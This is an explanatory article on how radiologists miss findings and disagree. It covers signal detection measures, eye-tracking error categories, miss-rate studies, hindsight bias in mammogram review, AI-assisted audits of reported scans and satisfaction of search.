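# Missed findings and disagreement among expert radiologists

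## How radiologists read scans and how their errors are measured

Radiologists are physicians who find and diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body. They read X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, and send a written report to the doctor who ordered the scan. Researchers have studied their errors since the late 1940s. Some of what radiologists fail to report is obvious even to a layperson once someone points it out, and two experienced radiologists can report different things from the same scan. Few other doctors leave such a good record of their mistakes. Brady (2016) points out in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that hospitals keep the images, so a colleague can check almost any reading years later.

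### From scan to report

Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, break a reading into four steps. The radiologist notices something that might matter (detection), decides that it is abnormal (recognition), works out what type of lesion it is (discrimination) and arrives at a diagnosis. The later steps depend on detection, because medical knowledge can't help with a spot that nobody noticed. A finding is anything in the scan that belongs in the report, such as a fracture, a misplaced tube or a lung nodule. Researchers often test radiologists with nodules, which are small round spots that may be early cancers.

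A chest X-ray flattens the whole chest into one picture, so the ribs, heart and blood vessels overlap, and a vessel or the end of a rib can look like a nodule. CT removes most of the overlap by imaging the body in thin slices, but it gives the radiologist far more to look through. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019), a chest CT can run to 1,000 images. A nodule between 4 and 10 mm across fills 0.01% or less of that volume and appears on only a handful of slices. As the radiologist scrolls up and down through the slices, vessels seem to slide across the screen, while a nodule appears suddenly and then disappears.

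Radiologists scroll in different ways. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which 24 radiologists searched lung CTs. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the depth of the chest. "Scanners" looked all over a slice before moving to the next. Neither group looked directly at all of the lung. Drillers found 60% of the nodules and scanners 48%, but the drillers were more experienced, so the comparison doesn't show which technique is better. Waite and colleagues cite a later study in which residents did better after being taught to drill than after being taught to scan.

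Radiologists learn most of this as residents, spending several years after medical school reading scans under the supervision of qualified colleagues. Teachers often tell them to inspect the anatomy in a fixed order so that they miss nothing. Little evidence supports this advice, though it is sensible. In studies that Waite and colleagues review, students who learned a fixed order covered more of the image but read chest X-rays no more accurately. Experts don't seem to follow such methods either. Radiologists learn to compare the left lung with the right, for example, but in one study fewer than 4% of their eye movements were comparisons of this kind.

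Much of the skill may come from reading many scans. Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues (2006), in *Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection*, tested five radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, before and after six months and 500 cases of training in reading them. Nobody taught them a search pattern, but by the end they searched much as radiologists do. The skill is also narrow. Radiologists did no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in the *Where's Waldo?* picture books.

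### Misses, false positives and the threshold between them

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest scans, 100 of which show cancer. The counts here are invented.

| | Reader reports cancer | Reader reports no cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Cancer absent | 90 (false positives) | 810 (correct rejections) | 900 |

A miss, or false negative, is a finding visible in the scan that the reader did not report. A false positive is a report of disease where there is none. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain the disease. If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, the prevalence is 10%. A reader who correctly classifies 80 of the 100 patients with cancer and 810 of the 900 without it has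 a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. This reader reports cancer in 170 patients, but fewer than half of them have it, because 90 of the reports are false positives.

A miss rate alone is a poor guide to skill. *Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data* reports that radiologists missed 41% of the nodules on one set of chest X-rays, while novices missed 45%. The novices may have been nearly as good, or they may have marked many more spots and hit some nodules by luck, in which case they would also have had more false positives.

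Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each scan gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?*, call this the "level of apparent abnormality" and stress that it depends on the reader's interpretation as well as on the image. Scans can be plotted along a line from "looks fine" on the left to "looks like cancer" on the right, where healthy scans form one bell curve and diseased scans form another further to the right. The curves overlap because some healthy lungs look suspicious and some cancers look harmless. The reader sets a threshold (also called a criterion) on the line and reports everything to the right of it. Diseased scans to the left are misses, and healthy scans to the right are false positives. Moving the threshold left reduces misses but adds false positives. To reduce both,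 the reader has to get the two curves further apart.

The distance between the peaks is the reader's discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. For the reader in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which makes d′ about 2.12. The position of the threshold is given by c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-positive rate)]. This value is zero when the threshold is midway between the peaks and rises as the reader demands more evidence. For the reader in the table, c is 0.22.

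A second reader with the same d′ might be much more reluctant to report cancer and give false positives on only 2% of healthy scans. The formula then gives a hit rate of about 53% and a c of 0.99. This reader misses 47 of 100 cancers, compared with 20 for the first reader, although both can tell diseased scans from healthy ones equally well. They differ in how willing they are to report cancer, so more perceptual training is unlikely to reduce that difference.

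Counting only misses can hide a drop in radiologists' ability to tell nodules from normal tissue. *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (Carmody, Nodine and Kundel, 1981) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest films either whole or cut into six sections. The sections should have made the search more thorough, but radiologists found the same number of nodules either way and gave 37% more false positives with the sections, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

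Researchers often summarise a reader's performance across all possible thresholds. They ask for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, treat each level of confidence as a threshold, and plot the hit rate against the false-positive rate at each one to get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan looks more suspicious to the reader than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the area equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. With this formula, both invented readers score 0.93.

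The simple formula for d′ assumes that the distributions for normal and abnormal scans are equally wide. If they aren't, d′ shifts with the threshold, and the area under the ROC curve is the safer measure. An ordinary ROC analysis also counts a reader as correct for calling an abnormal scan abnormal because of the wrong spot. Manning, Ethell and Donovan used a variant, AFROC, that counts a hit only when the reader marks the nodule itself.

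### Errors and discrepancies

All of these measures require a reference standard, which is a way of knowing which scans were diseased. Experimenters can create one. Carmody and colleagues printed the shadow of a small disk onto normal chest films, so they knew exactly where every "nodule" was, though the films were somewhat less realistic. In a hospital, the reference standard might be a biopsy, an operation, the patient's later history or the opinion of an expert panel. Biopsies are the most convincing, but few patients have one, and most of those who do were already suspected of having disease.

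A radiologist's reading is usually judged against those of other radiologists. Brady gives the commonly accepted definition of an interpretive error as a reading that departs substantially from the consensus of one's peers, but admits that this is loose. For many supposed errors Brady prefers the term "discrepancy", a difference between two readings of the same scan, whichever is right. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is correct, because two readers can share the same wrong interpretation, as Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*. A study that compares one radiologist with another therefore measures discrepancy, which can be converted into an error rate only by assuming that one of the two was right. Expert panels have a further problem when they know how the patient fared, because a tumour is easier to see for someone who knows it is there.

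### Findings not seen and findings misjudged

Reviews usually divide radiologists' mistakes into perceptual errors, where the radiologist doesn't see the finding, and interpretive errors (often called "cognitive"), where the radiologist sees it but misjudges what it is or how much it matters. Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80% of the total and interpretive errors at 20–40%.

The first figure, 60–80%, is the share of errors that are omissions, whatever their cause. If a report doesn't mention a nodule, reviewers can't tell from it whether the radiologist overlooked the nodule or considered it and dismissed it, and nobody tracks radiologists' eyes during ordinary clinical work. Waite and colleagues acknowledge that in practice reviewers label all omissions "perceptual", including in their own review.

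To find out what happened in an omission, researchers record where the reader was looking. The eyes rest on a point for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jump to the next, and only the centre of gaze gives fine detail. In 1978 the radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine, with Dennis Carmody, used such recordings from searches of chest X-rays to divide misses into three kinds. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, report the cut-offs and the results:

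- In a search error, the reader's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. These made up about 30% of the misses.
- In a recognition error, the gaze landed within that distance but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds (25%).
- In a decision error, it stayed longer than that and the reader still reported nothing (45%).

By these numbers, the reader had probably noticed something and dismissed it in nearly half of the omissions. If the same proportion applied to Brady's 60–80%, truly unseen findings would fall to roughly 33–44% of all errors. This estimate is rough because one figure comes from reviews of clinical work and the other from a laboratory search for nodules.

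The split has held up fairly well for mammograms. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, tracked 17 radiologists through 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained masses, and classed 25% of the misses as search errors, 25% as recognition errors and 50% as decision errors. They used a time limit of 500 milliseconds, but other researchers have used one second. Lengthening the limit turns some decision errors into recognition errors, and widening the circle around the gaze turns search errors into one of the other two kinds, even if the reader does nothing differently.

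### What gaze time can and cannot show

Gaze is fairly good evidence about search. If the eyes never went near a nodule, the reader can't have examined it closely, but may still have noticed it in peripheral vision. Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment that flashed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds. Detection dropped by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze, but readers still caught some nodules. Asking readers where they looked is no substitute for using an eye tracker. When ordinary viewers searched a scene for three seconds, their memory of where they had looked was no better than their guesses about where another person would have looked.

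The distinction between recognition and decision errors is much less reliable. Kundel and Nodine took a long gaze to mean that the reader had recognised the nodule and then judged it wrongly. Brunyé and colleagues object that people also look for a long time at things they can't make out. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that different abnormalities also take different amounts of time to recognise, so a single cut-off for gaze time will misclassify some misses.

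Radiologists' viewing times for missed nodules and for correctly dismissed normal patches overlap. In the 2006 study by Manning and colleagues, radiologists had looked for more than a second at half of the nodules they missed, and at about a fifth of the normal patches they correctly dismissed. No reader in any group correctly dismissed a patch after looking at it for more than 3 seconds. A "no" after a very long look therefore probably meant a missed nodule, but a look of one second didn't reliably show whether the reader was right.

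Carmody and colleagues found evidence for decision errors that doesn't depend on gaze time. They counted how often a radiologist looked at a nodule, looked at least 5 degrees away and then looked back, as if checking it against normal anatomy. Radiologists did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83% of those they reported with low confidence and 86% of those they looked at but failed to report. The last figure is hard to explain if they simply didn't notice the nodules. The experiment was small, with four radiologists viewing the same ten images six times each, but it is stronger evidence than gaze time alone that radiologists consider some nodules and wrongly dismiss them.

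In another of their experiments, trained viewers missed some nodules even when looking directly at them. The three viewers stared at a cross marking the spot where a nodule might be, then saw a chest image for up to 480 milliseconds. They identified the most visible nodules every time, but the least visible ones only 53% of the time. Showing the image for longer than 180 milliseconds did not help.

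Most of this work used flat images, and the proportions may be different in CT. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* gives the rate of search errors in lung CT as 60% for radiologists classed as "scanners" and 30% for "drillers". In another CT study, reported by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists spent an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds on a scan and searched 26.7% of the lung tissue. Each reader's gaze still passed near between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules. One reader reported only 47 of the 100 nodules their gaze passed near, and another reported 103 of 124.

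## How often radiologists miss visible findings

Between 1949 and 1959 L. Henry Garland, a radiologist in California, published a series of articles on how often doctors make mistakes, focusing mostly on X-rays. *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) cites his 1949 finding that radiologists misread 33% of positive films, meaning films that contained an abnormality, when judged against the consensus of a group of experts. In 1959 Garland reported that experienced radiologists missed 30% of positive chest films and saw disease on 2% of the normal ones. Outside radiology, his articles reported that eight experienced internists examining patients with emphysema agreed only 15% of the time on whether its simplest signs were present, and that 59 hospital laboratories had an error rate of 28% in reporting chemical analyses.

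One of Garland's friends, a well-known professor of radiology, hoped Garland's research would stop because it was "so morale-disturbing". Others believed the numbers but told Garland that they would do better in everyday work than "those busy investigators". They were partly right. The error rate in everyday work is far below 30%, but much of the difference comes from how the rates are calculated.

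### How 4% and 30% can both be right

Garland explained the arithmetic with an example. Of 100 films, 10 are positive and 90 are negative. A reader misses three of the positive films and reports disease on two of the negative ones. Five readings out of 100 are wrong, so the error rate is 5%. But the point of reading the films was to find the ten patients with disease, and the reader missed three of them, which is 30%. (Garland also offered a "combined" rate of about 32%. This adds a share of the ten positive films to a share of the ninety negative ones, so it isn't a share of anything.)

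Studies of daily practice measure errors as a share of all readings. A University of Texas team found errors in 4.4% of readings at six community hospitals, and a review of more than 20,000 examinations by over 250 radiologists found errors in 3–3.5%. Waite, Farooq and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4%, or 40 million errors a year worldwide. If 12% of scans are positive and radiologists miss a third of those, they misread 4% of all scans (0.12 × 1/3 = 0.04).

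This calculation shows that the two figures are compatible, but the 12% was chosen to produce that result. The calculation also leaves out false positives and assumes that the checker finds every miss. If radiologists wrongly report disease on 2% of the remaining 88% of scans, the total rises to nearly 6%. A second reader who also misses a third of positive scans, independently of the first, would catch only two thirds of the first reader's misses, or 2.7% of all readings.

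In some hospitals far more than 12% of scans are abnormal. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, found that 30.5% of chest X-ray reports at a Dutch general hospital described an abnormality. If the radiologists had missed a third of the abnormal films, as radiologists did in a test on films that researchers picked, they would have missed something on another 15% of all the X-rays they read. That is several times the rate in any of the studies of daily practice. Many abnormalities in ordinary work are probably large or already known from earlier scans, so radiologists probably miss far fewer than a third of them.

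### How hard anyone looks for the misses

Published rates vary widely, even when all readings are the denominator. Taylor (2017), in *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, describes a children's radiology department in Boston that had reviewed more than 477,000 cases since 2003. Reviewers compared the original reports with a second reading of the images and with the patients' outcomes. They found 11,346 discrepancies, or 2.4%.

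Cascade, Kazerooni and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Competence in the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, reported on 485,661 chest X-rays read by radiologists in their university department between 1994 and 1999. Members of the department could submit an X-ray when they noticed that two people had interpreted it differently, and a quarterly peer review graded it anonymously months later. The reviewers classified 243 readings as misses, or 0.05% of the total.

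The almost 50-fold gap between the two departments surely comes at least partly from how they counted errors. Nobody rechecked the half a million chest X-rays, so a miss was counted only if a colleague noticed and reported it. Taylor's figure from Boston also covers every kind of scan and discrepancy, while the other covers only missed diagnoses on chest X-rays.

The low figure is only a minimum estimate of how much radiologists miss, but it was good enough for its purpose of comparing radiologists with one another. Chest specialists did not differ detectably among themselves in how often they made clear misses, while radiologists from other specialties made significantly more. The reviewers also considered most of the 243 misses excusable. They graded 184 as very difficult or impossible to diagnose, 50 as diagnoses a radiologist should make most of the time, and nine as diagnoses a radiologist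 should almost always make.

### Cancers visible on earlier scans

Researchers also find misses by rechecking the earlier scans of patients with a confirmed tumour. In scans that a radiologist had called normal, they often see something at the spot where the tumour later turned up. A team led by Heelan reviewed the earlier chest X-rays of patients whose lung cancer was found at a routine annual screening, and saw evidence of cancer in 65% of them.

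The figure was even higher for CT. *Many lung cancers visible on prior imaging studies*, by Wolman and Maxwell, summarises a study in which three radiologists reviewed the screening CTs of 104 patients who had received a negative result a year before their diagnosis. In 56 patients (54%), they could see a nodule that the first reader had not reported. In another 24 (23%), the first reader had reported a nodule but judged it harmless. The other 24 patients had no visible nodule. The overlooked nodules tended to be smaller than 3 mm or about as wide as the surrounding blood vessels.

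The study included only patients whose earlier scan a radiologist had called negative, so 77% is not the share of lung cancers that radiologists miss. Suppose that radiologists screen a population with 400 visible lung cancers and correctly report 320 of them. Suppose also that another 24 patients have cancers too small to see. A year later, all 104 patients with unreported cancers have a diagnosis, and a review of their earlier scans finds that 80 of the 104 cancers, or 77%, were visible. Yet the radiologists missed only 20% of the visible cancers in the population.

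In a 1999 Dutch study, about 19% of patients with lung cancer had an earlier chest X-ray on which the radiologist had missed a tumour that was visible in retrospect, according to Relias Media's *The Miss Rate of Lung Cancer in Chest Radiograph Interpretation*. Overlapping structures had obscured most of these tumours. In 43% of the missed cases, the tumour grew from the smallest size class (T1) into the next (T2) before it was diagnosed.

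A delayed diagnosis is not always a radiologist's miss, so reviewers also have to check what the first report said. Tokgöz Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues (2025), in *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, studied 76 lung cancer patients in Istanbul who had earlier chest imaging. Two chest physicians and a radiologist compared the old images with the ones that led to the diagnosis, and classed the lesions of 30 patients (39%) as "unrecognized". But for seven of the 30, a radiologist had described the lesion in the CT report, and the patient either never heard about it or never came back to discuss it. Excluding those seven lowers the share to 30%.

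### What hindsight adds

Reviewers in such studies know that the patient had cancer, and often where. Brady discusses the resulting hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once one knows it. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, whom Brady quotes, saw this effect in malpractice trials. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even jurors can see it, and they are hard to convince that a trained radiologist had any excuse for missing it.

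The best evidence on how much knowing about a cancer changes a radiologist's review comes from breast screening, where researchers have had the same mammograms reviewed with and without that knowledge. Most of these studies used interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds after a normal mammogram. Some interval cancers were not there at the time of screening or don't show on a mammogram, so even a perfect reader would not find them. Others left signs that range from harmless-looking to obvious. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, up to 50% of breast cancers have some visible sign on earlier screening mammograms.

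*Previous Mammograms in Patients With Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma* (Harvey and colleagues, 1993) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 73 patients whose cancers were too small to feel. Reviewers first read these mammograms without knowing that the patients later had cancer, and the films were then compared with the mammograms that showed the cancer. In Stockholm, Moberg and colleagues mixed the films of 59 interval cancers with 416 others, most of them normal, and also had readers review interval cancers alone. McCann (1999) summarises the results in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*. In a larger Norwegian study, *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists reviewed 231 interval cancers under several sets of rules.

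Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, hid the cancers most thoroughly. They changed the identifying details on the films of 21 interval cancers and added them, never more than one at a time, to the daily work of three experienced radiologists, who didn't know they were taking part in a review. They compared this with the clinic's usual review, in which radiologists know that they are taking part in a special exercise and that interval cancers are mixed in with normal films.

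| Review | Cancers | Called visible or missed by less informed reviewers | Called visible or missed by better informed reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | 73 | 41% | 75% |
| Stockholm, from McCann | 59 | 12–15% | 25–27% |
| Norway, from *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* | 231 | 20% | 36% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | 14% | 29% |

In all four studies, the better informed reviewers identified roughly twice as many findings as the less informed ones. Part of the difference arises because reviewers who know where the tumour is don't have to search for it. But readers in Stockholm who reviewed only interval cancers seem to have known only that every woman had cancer, not where it was. One group of them marked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the correct location. They had apparently become more willing to report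 findings, which is known in signal detection theory as lowering the threshold.

A reviewer with a lower threshold for suspicion can double the number of cancers counted as "missed" without seeing any better than the original reader. Suppose early cancers are so faint that a reader's d′ is only 1. If the reader recalls 5% of healthy women for further tests, they detect 26% of the cancers. If they recall 20% of healthy women, they detect 56%, but in a screening clinic they would also raise four times as many false alarms. A reviewer whose films all come from cancer patients has no healthy women to recall, so a low threshold produces no false alarms.

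In a small study, Gordon and colleagues describe the usual review as a mix of 17–20 interval cancers and 80 normal mammograms, so about a fifth of the films come from women with cancer. Other researchers would call this a blind review, yet it produced six "missed" cancers, compared with three when the films were disguised. The disguised cancers were probably also harder to find because cancer was rarer among the films. A difference of three cancers is too small to establish an exact ratio, but if the ratio held in Norway, the 20% from the less informed reviewers there would fall to about 10%. Researchers rarely disguise the films, and *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* notes that they more often just mix the cancers with normal mammograms.

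The miss rate also depends heavily on how a study defines a miss. In the Norwegian study, the rate was 16.8% when a cancer counted as missed if at least four of the six radiologists scored it "probably benign" or worse. The rate was 1.3%, or three of 231 cancers, when at least four had to score it "probably malignant" or worse.

Blind review is biased in the opposite direction, toward undercounting missed cancers, because the new reader may overlook a cancer for the same reason the first reader did. Informed review is therefore better for estimating how many cancers were visible at all on the film, and blind review is better for estimating how many a competent colleague would have caught. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating the number from informed review as a count of errors. Most of the cancers that their reviewers could see only in retrospect looked like a patch of breast tissue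 slightly denser than on the other side, which many healthy women also have.

### Audits that run AI over finished readings

Hospitals can use AI to audit thousands of consecutive scans without waiting for patients to fall ill. The software analyses scans that radiologists have already reported, and doctors check those where its results differ from the report. This method avoids selecting patients by what happened to them later, but it doesn't count findings that both the radiologist and the software missed.

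Topff and colleagues ran such an audit in 2024 on 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. The software's findings differed from the radiologist's report for 5,289 of them. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed these in about three seconds each on average and kept 47 that seemed to contain a clinically relevant miss. Radiologists at the hospitals confirmed 35, or 0.1% of all the X-rays, and most of the misses were lung nodules. Two earlier audits, which looked only at X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, found relevant misses in 2.4% and 11.3%. Most reports in the Dutch study were also normal, so the different denominators explain little of the gap. Differences in what was judged "relevant" probably explain more, and so may the speed of the vendor radiologist's review.

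Bleeding in the skull leaves less room for such judgements. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems on 3,902 head CTs from a Stockholm emergency hospital, where a second radiologist rereads every scan within a few days. They confirmed 176 bleeds. The first reader, typically a resident, had missed 24 of these (13.6%), and the second reader eight (4.5%). The first readers had also reported 21 bleeds that weren't there, so their overall error rate was 45 out of 3,902, or 1.2%. As with Garland's figures, the error rate is much lower when the denominator is all scans rather than only the confirmed abnormalities.

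The second figure is still a minimum, because nobody rechecked a scan when both radiologists and all three AI systems read it as negative. A bleed that both radiologists missed could therefore be counted only if an AI system flagged it, and two of the three systems caught fewer than two thirds of all the bleeds.

In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025) used AI software to search 5,042 CT scans from a London hospital group for incidental pulmonary embolism, meaning blood clots in the lung arteries on a scan ordered for another reason. The software flagged 93 scans, and radiologists confirmed clots in 81 of them. The original reports had not mentioned the clots in 11 of those 81 scans (14%).

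The radiologists also checked a random sample of 106 scans that the AI had called negative and found clots in three. The study assumes that the roughly 4,800 unchecked negative scans contained no clots. If the sample was typical, they contained about 135. Three cases are too few for a good estimate, and the study's confidence interval implies a range from about 40 to nearly 400. Even 40 would increase the count of 81 by about half. Nobody knows how many of these additional clots the original radiologists reported, so the 14% miss rate applies only to clots that this AI could find.

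A hospital in Dublin put the same company's software into daily use. O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, compared four months before the change with the same months a year later. Radiologists reported incidental clots on 0.35% of scans before and 0.63% after. If clots were equally common in both periods, radiologists without the software had been missing at least 45% of the clots they would have found with it. This estimate is based on only 52 clots. The software caught 21 of the 35 clots in the second period, enough to account for the whole increase, but radiologists might have found some of those without it. They may also have started checking the lung arteries more carefully.

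Radiologists missed an estimated 14% of incidental clots in London and about 45% in Dublin, and *When Cancer Clots* (2026) cites retrospective studies with miss rates of 50–79%. It isn't clear how much harm these misses do. O'Herlihy and colleagues describe a study in which 72% of the incidental clots found with AI had initially gone unreported. Most of the unreported clots shrank or disappeared without treatment, though in almost a quarter of the patients the clot grew or a new one appeared.

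Misses can look very rare when an audit covers a whole patient population. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* describes a trial in which an AI system for liver cancer served as an extra reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. Doctors working with the system found 51 previously missed lesions, about one for every 200 patients. Fifteen were malignant, and radiologists amended 37 reports.

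### Whether radiologists have improved since Garland

Waite, Farooq and colleagues report that error rates in academic studies of radiology range from 13% to 90%, depending on the type of scan, the experimental conditions and the definition of an error. They and others also write that the error rate has not improved in seven decades. A University of Missouri study found an error rate of 30% in 1976, and many later studies have found similar rates. But the range is so wide that someone could find a 30% rate for any decade, so these similar results don't prove that the error rate has stayed the same. The first readers in Stockholm missed less than half as many bleeds as Garland's radiologists missed positive films, but this doesn't prove progress either.

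Imaging has changed too much since 1949 to compare miss rates directly. Most of the increase in Dublin was in clots in the segmental arteries, which are fairly small branches. Radiologists reported four of these before the software arrived and 23 afterwards. These clots were found on CT, which did not exist in 1949. Better scanners make more disease visible, so radiologists can find more of it than their predecessors did and still miss the same share of what is visible.

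Researchers tend to choose cases that are difficult for the radiologists of their day, because an experiment in which every reader finds everything is useless for comparing readers. If they keep doing so, the miss rate in experiments will stay roughly constant even if radiologists improve.

The reported miss rate can change substantially with how a study defines a finding and counts doubtful cases. In *Clinical Validation of Commercial AI Software* (2025), radiologists had failed to mention 45% of vertebral fractures on CT scans taken for other reasons when a fracture was defined as a 20% loss of height, but 33% when the cutoff was 25%. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (2026), radiologists correctly identified 160 of 197 hip fractures on X-rays, missed 15 and were doubtful about 22. The study reports a sensitivity of 91.4%, which excludes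 the doubtful cases (160 of 175). With those cases included, radiologists made a definite diagnosis in 81.2%.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether radiologists have improved. A fair test would have today's radiologists read Garland's films with the same instructions, and would score them against the same expert consensus. Even then, the result would apply only to plain X-rays, and much of what radiologists now miss is on CT.

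## Missing a second finding after the first: satisfaction of search

In satisfaction of search, a radiologist misses a further finding because they have already found one. Taylor gives the example of a seven-year-old boy with a painful, stiff elbow after a fall. His X-rays showed two subtle fractures and a dislocation, but the radiologist found only the fractures. The name comes from the explanation, proposed by researchers in the 1960s, that finding something satisfies the reader, who then stops looking. Psychologists often say "subsequent search miss" instead, to avoid assuming a cause.

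Readers who make this error are searching for the kind of thing they miss. This distinguishes the error from inattentional blindness, in which readers miss objects they weren't looking for. *How did I miss that?* also distinguishes it from missing an incidental finding, such as a cancer on a scan ordered to look for pneumonia. The cancer may be the only abnormality on the scan, with no first finding to distract the reader.

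*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues, cites an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain reading errors. But it is hard to attribute any single miss to the effect, since the radiologist might have overlooked the boy's dislocation even if the boy had no fracture.

### The same lesion with and without another

Detection rates in patients with several findings look like strong evidence for the effect. Taylor cites a study of bone X-rays by Ashman and colleagues (2000), in which radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones.

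Readers with no satisfaction of search could produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose every X-ray shows two equally visible fractures, and a reader has a 53% chance of finding each one, whether or not they find the other. The reader will find at least one fracture on 78% of the X-rays (1 − 0.47² = 0.78). On those X-rays, they will find the other one 36% of the time (0.53² / 0.78 = 0.36). If "first" means whichever finding the reader spotted first, chance could explain most of the drop. Real fractures also differ in visibility, and readers tend to find the obvious one first, so the harder one counts as the second.

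Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, got around this problem by adding simulated nodules to real chest films. Each film with a "native" lesion, meaning one the patient really had, existed in two versions, with and without a simulated nodule elsewhere in the chest. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers scored only the radiologists' reports of the native lesion. Because that lesion was identical in both versions, any difference in accuracy had to come from the nodule. The researchers chose nodules because few other abnormalities could be simulated realistically on an X-ray.

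Radiologists detected the native lesions less accurately when the film also contained a nodule. The average area under their ROC curves fell significantly (p = 0.025), so they became worse at telling diseased from healthy rather than just raising their thresholds for reporting a lesion. The evidence was weaker when the researchers pooled all the readers into one curve (p = 0.080 for the area).

This design compares films with and without a nodule, whether or not the radiologist noticed the nodule first, so it cannot show that noticing the nodule causes the misses. Adamo and colleagues point out that a second abnormality might interfere merely by being there, which they call the "mere presence effect".

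Samuel (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, tested eight radiologists on similar images and found the reverse of the 1990 result. Native abnormalities made the added nodules harder to detect (P < .005), but the nodules did not impair detection of native abnormalities. Samuel concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones. This may explain why the two results differ, since the added nodules in a follow-up to the 1990 experiment were more conspicuous than the native lesions.

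### Patients with several fractures

The effect also appears when the two findings are on different images. *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 1994) used 65 simulated accident victims, each assembled from the X-rays of several real patients chosen to look like one person. Forty-six had a subtle fracture, the target. In one condition, no other X-ray showed a fracture. In the other, the researchers replaced one of the normal X-rays with one showing an additional fracture. Readers detected the target less accurately when they had reported the additional fracture. The target X-ray was the same in both conditions, so clutter near the target can't explain this.

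In *Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients*, Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues (2007) found that a minor fracture distracted readers from other fractures, but they found no such effect for a serious one. They used 70 simulated patients, each with images of three parts of the body, and put the added fracture in the first part. When it was a minor fracture of a limb, 12 readers became substantially worse at detecting subtle fractures in the other two parts (P < .01). When it was a dangerous fracture of the neck or pelvis, neither another 12 radiology readers nor 17 orthopaedic readers showed this effect.

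The dangerous fractures usually appeared on CT rather than X-ray, so the type of image might have been responsible. But *Satisfaction of search for subtle skeletal fractures* (2012) tested 24 participants on X-rays of major injuries, and its result also suggests that serious injuries don't cause the effect. A shattered pelvis may alert readers to other possible injuries by showing that the accident was violent. These results fit badly with the idea that a finding "satisfies" the reader, because a life-threatening fracture should satisfy any reader.

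### Whether readers stop looking too soon

In 1991, Berbaum's group timed radiologists reading chest films with and without an added nodule. The radiologists missed more of the films' original lesions when the nodule was present, but they spent just as long on those films. If they had quit after the first finding, they should have spent less time on them.

The group then recorded where 20 radiologists looked as they read ten films with and without a nodule (*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998). Nine of the films contained native abnormalities. On films with a nodule, the radiologists looked at the native abnormalities they missed for 9.4 seconds. On films without one, they looked at the native abnormalities they found for 9.5 seconds before reporting them. A comparison of missed abnormalities alone gave 7.80 seconds with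 a nodule and 7.45 seconds without. The radiologists evidently did not stop searching before they reached the lesions. Radiologists in Samuel's experiment also looked at about 90% of the nodules they missed.

Many researchers considered the question settled. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* states flatly that it is incorrect to attribute these misses to stopping the search early, though the name "satisfaction of search" has stuck.

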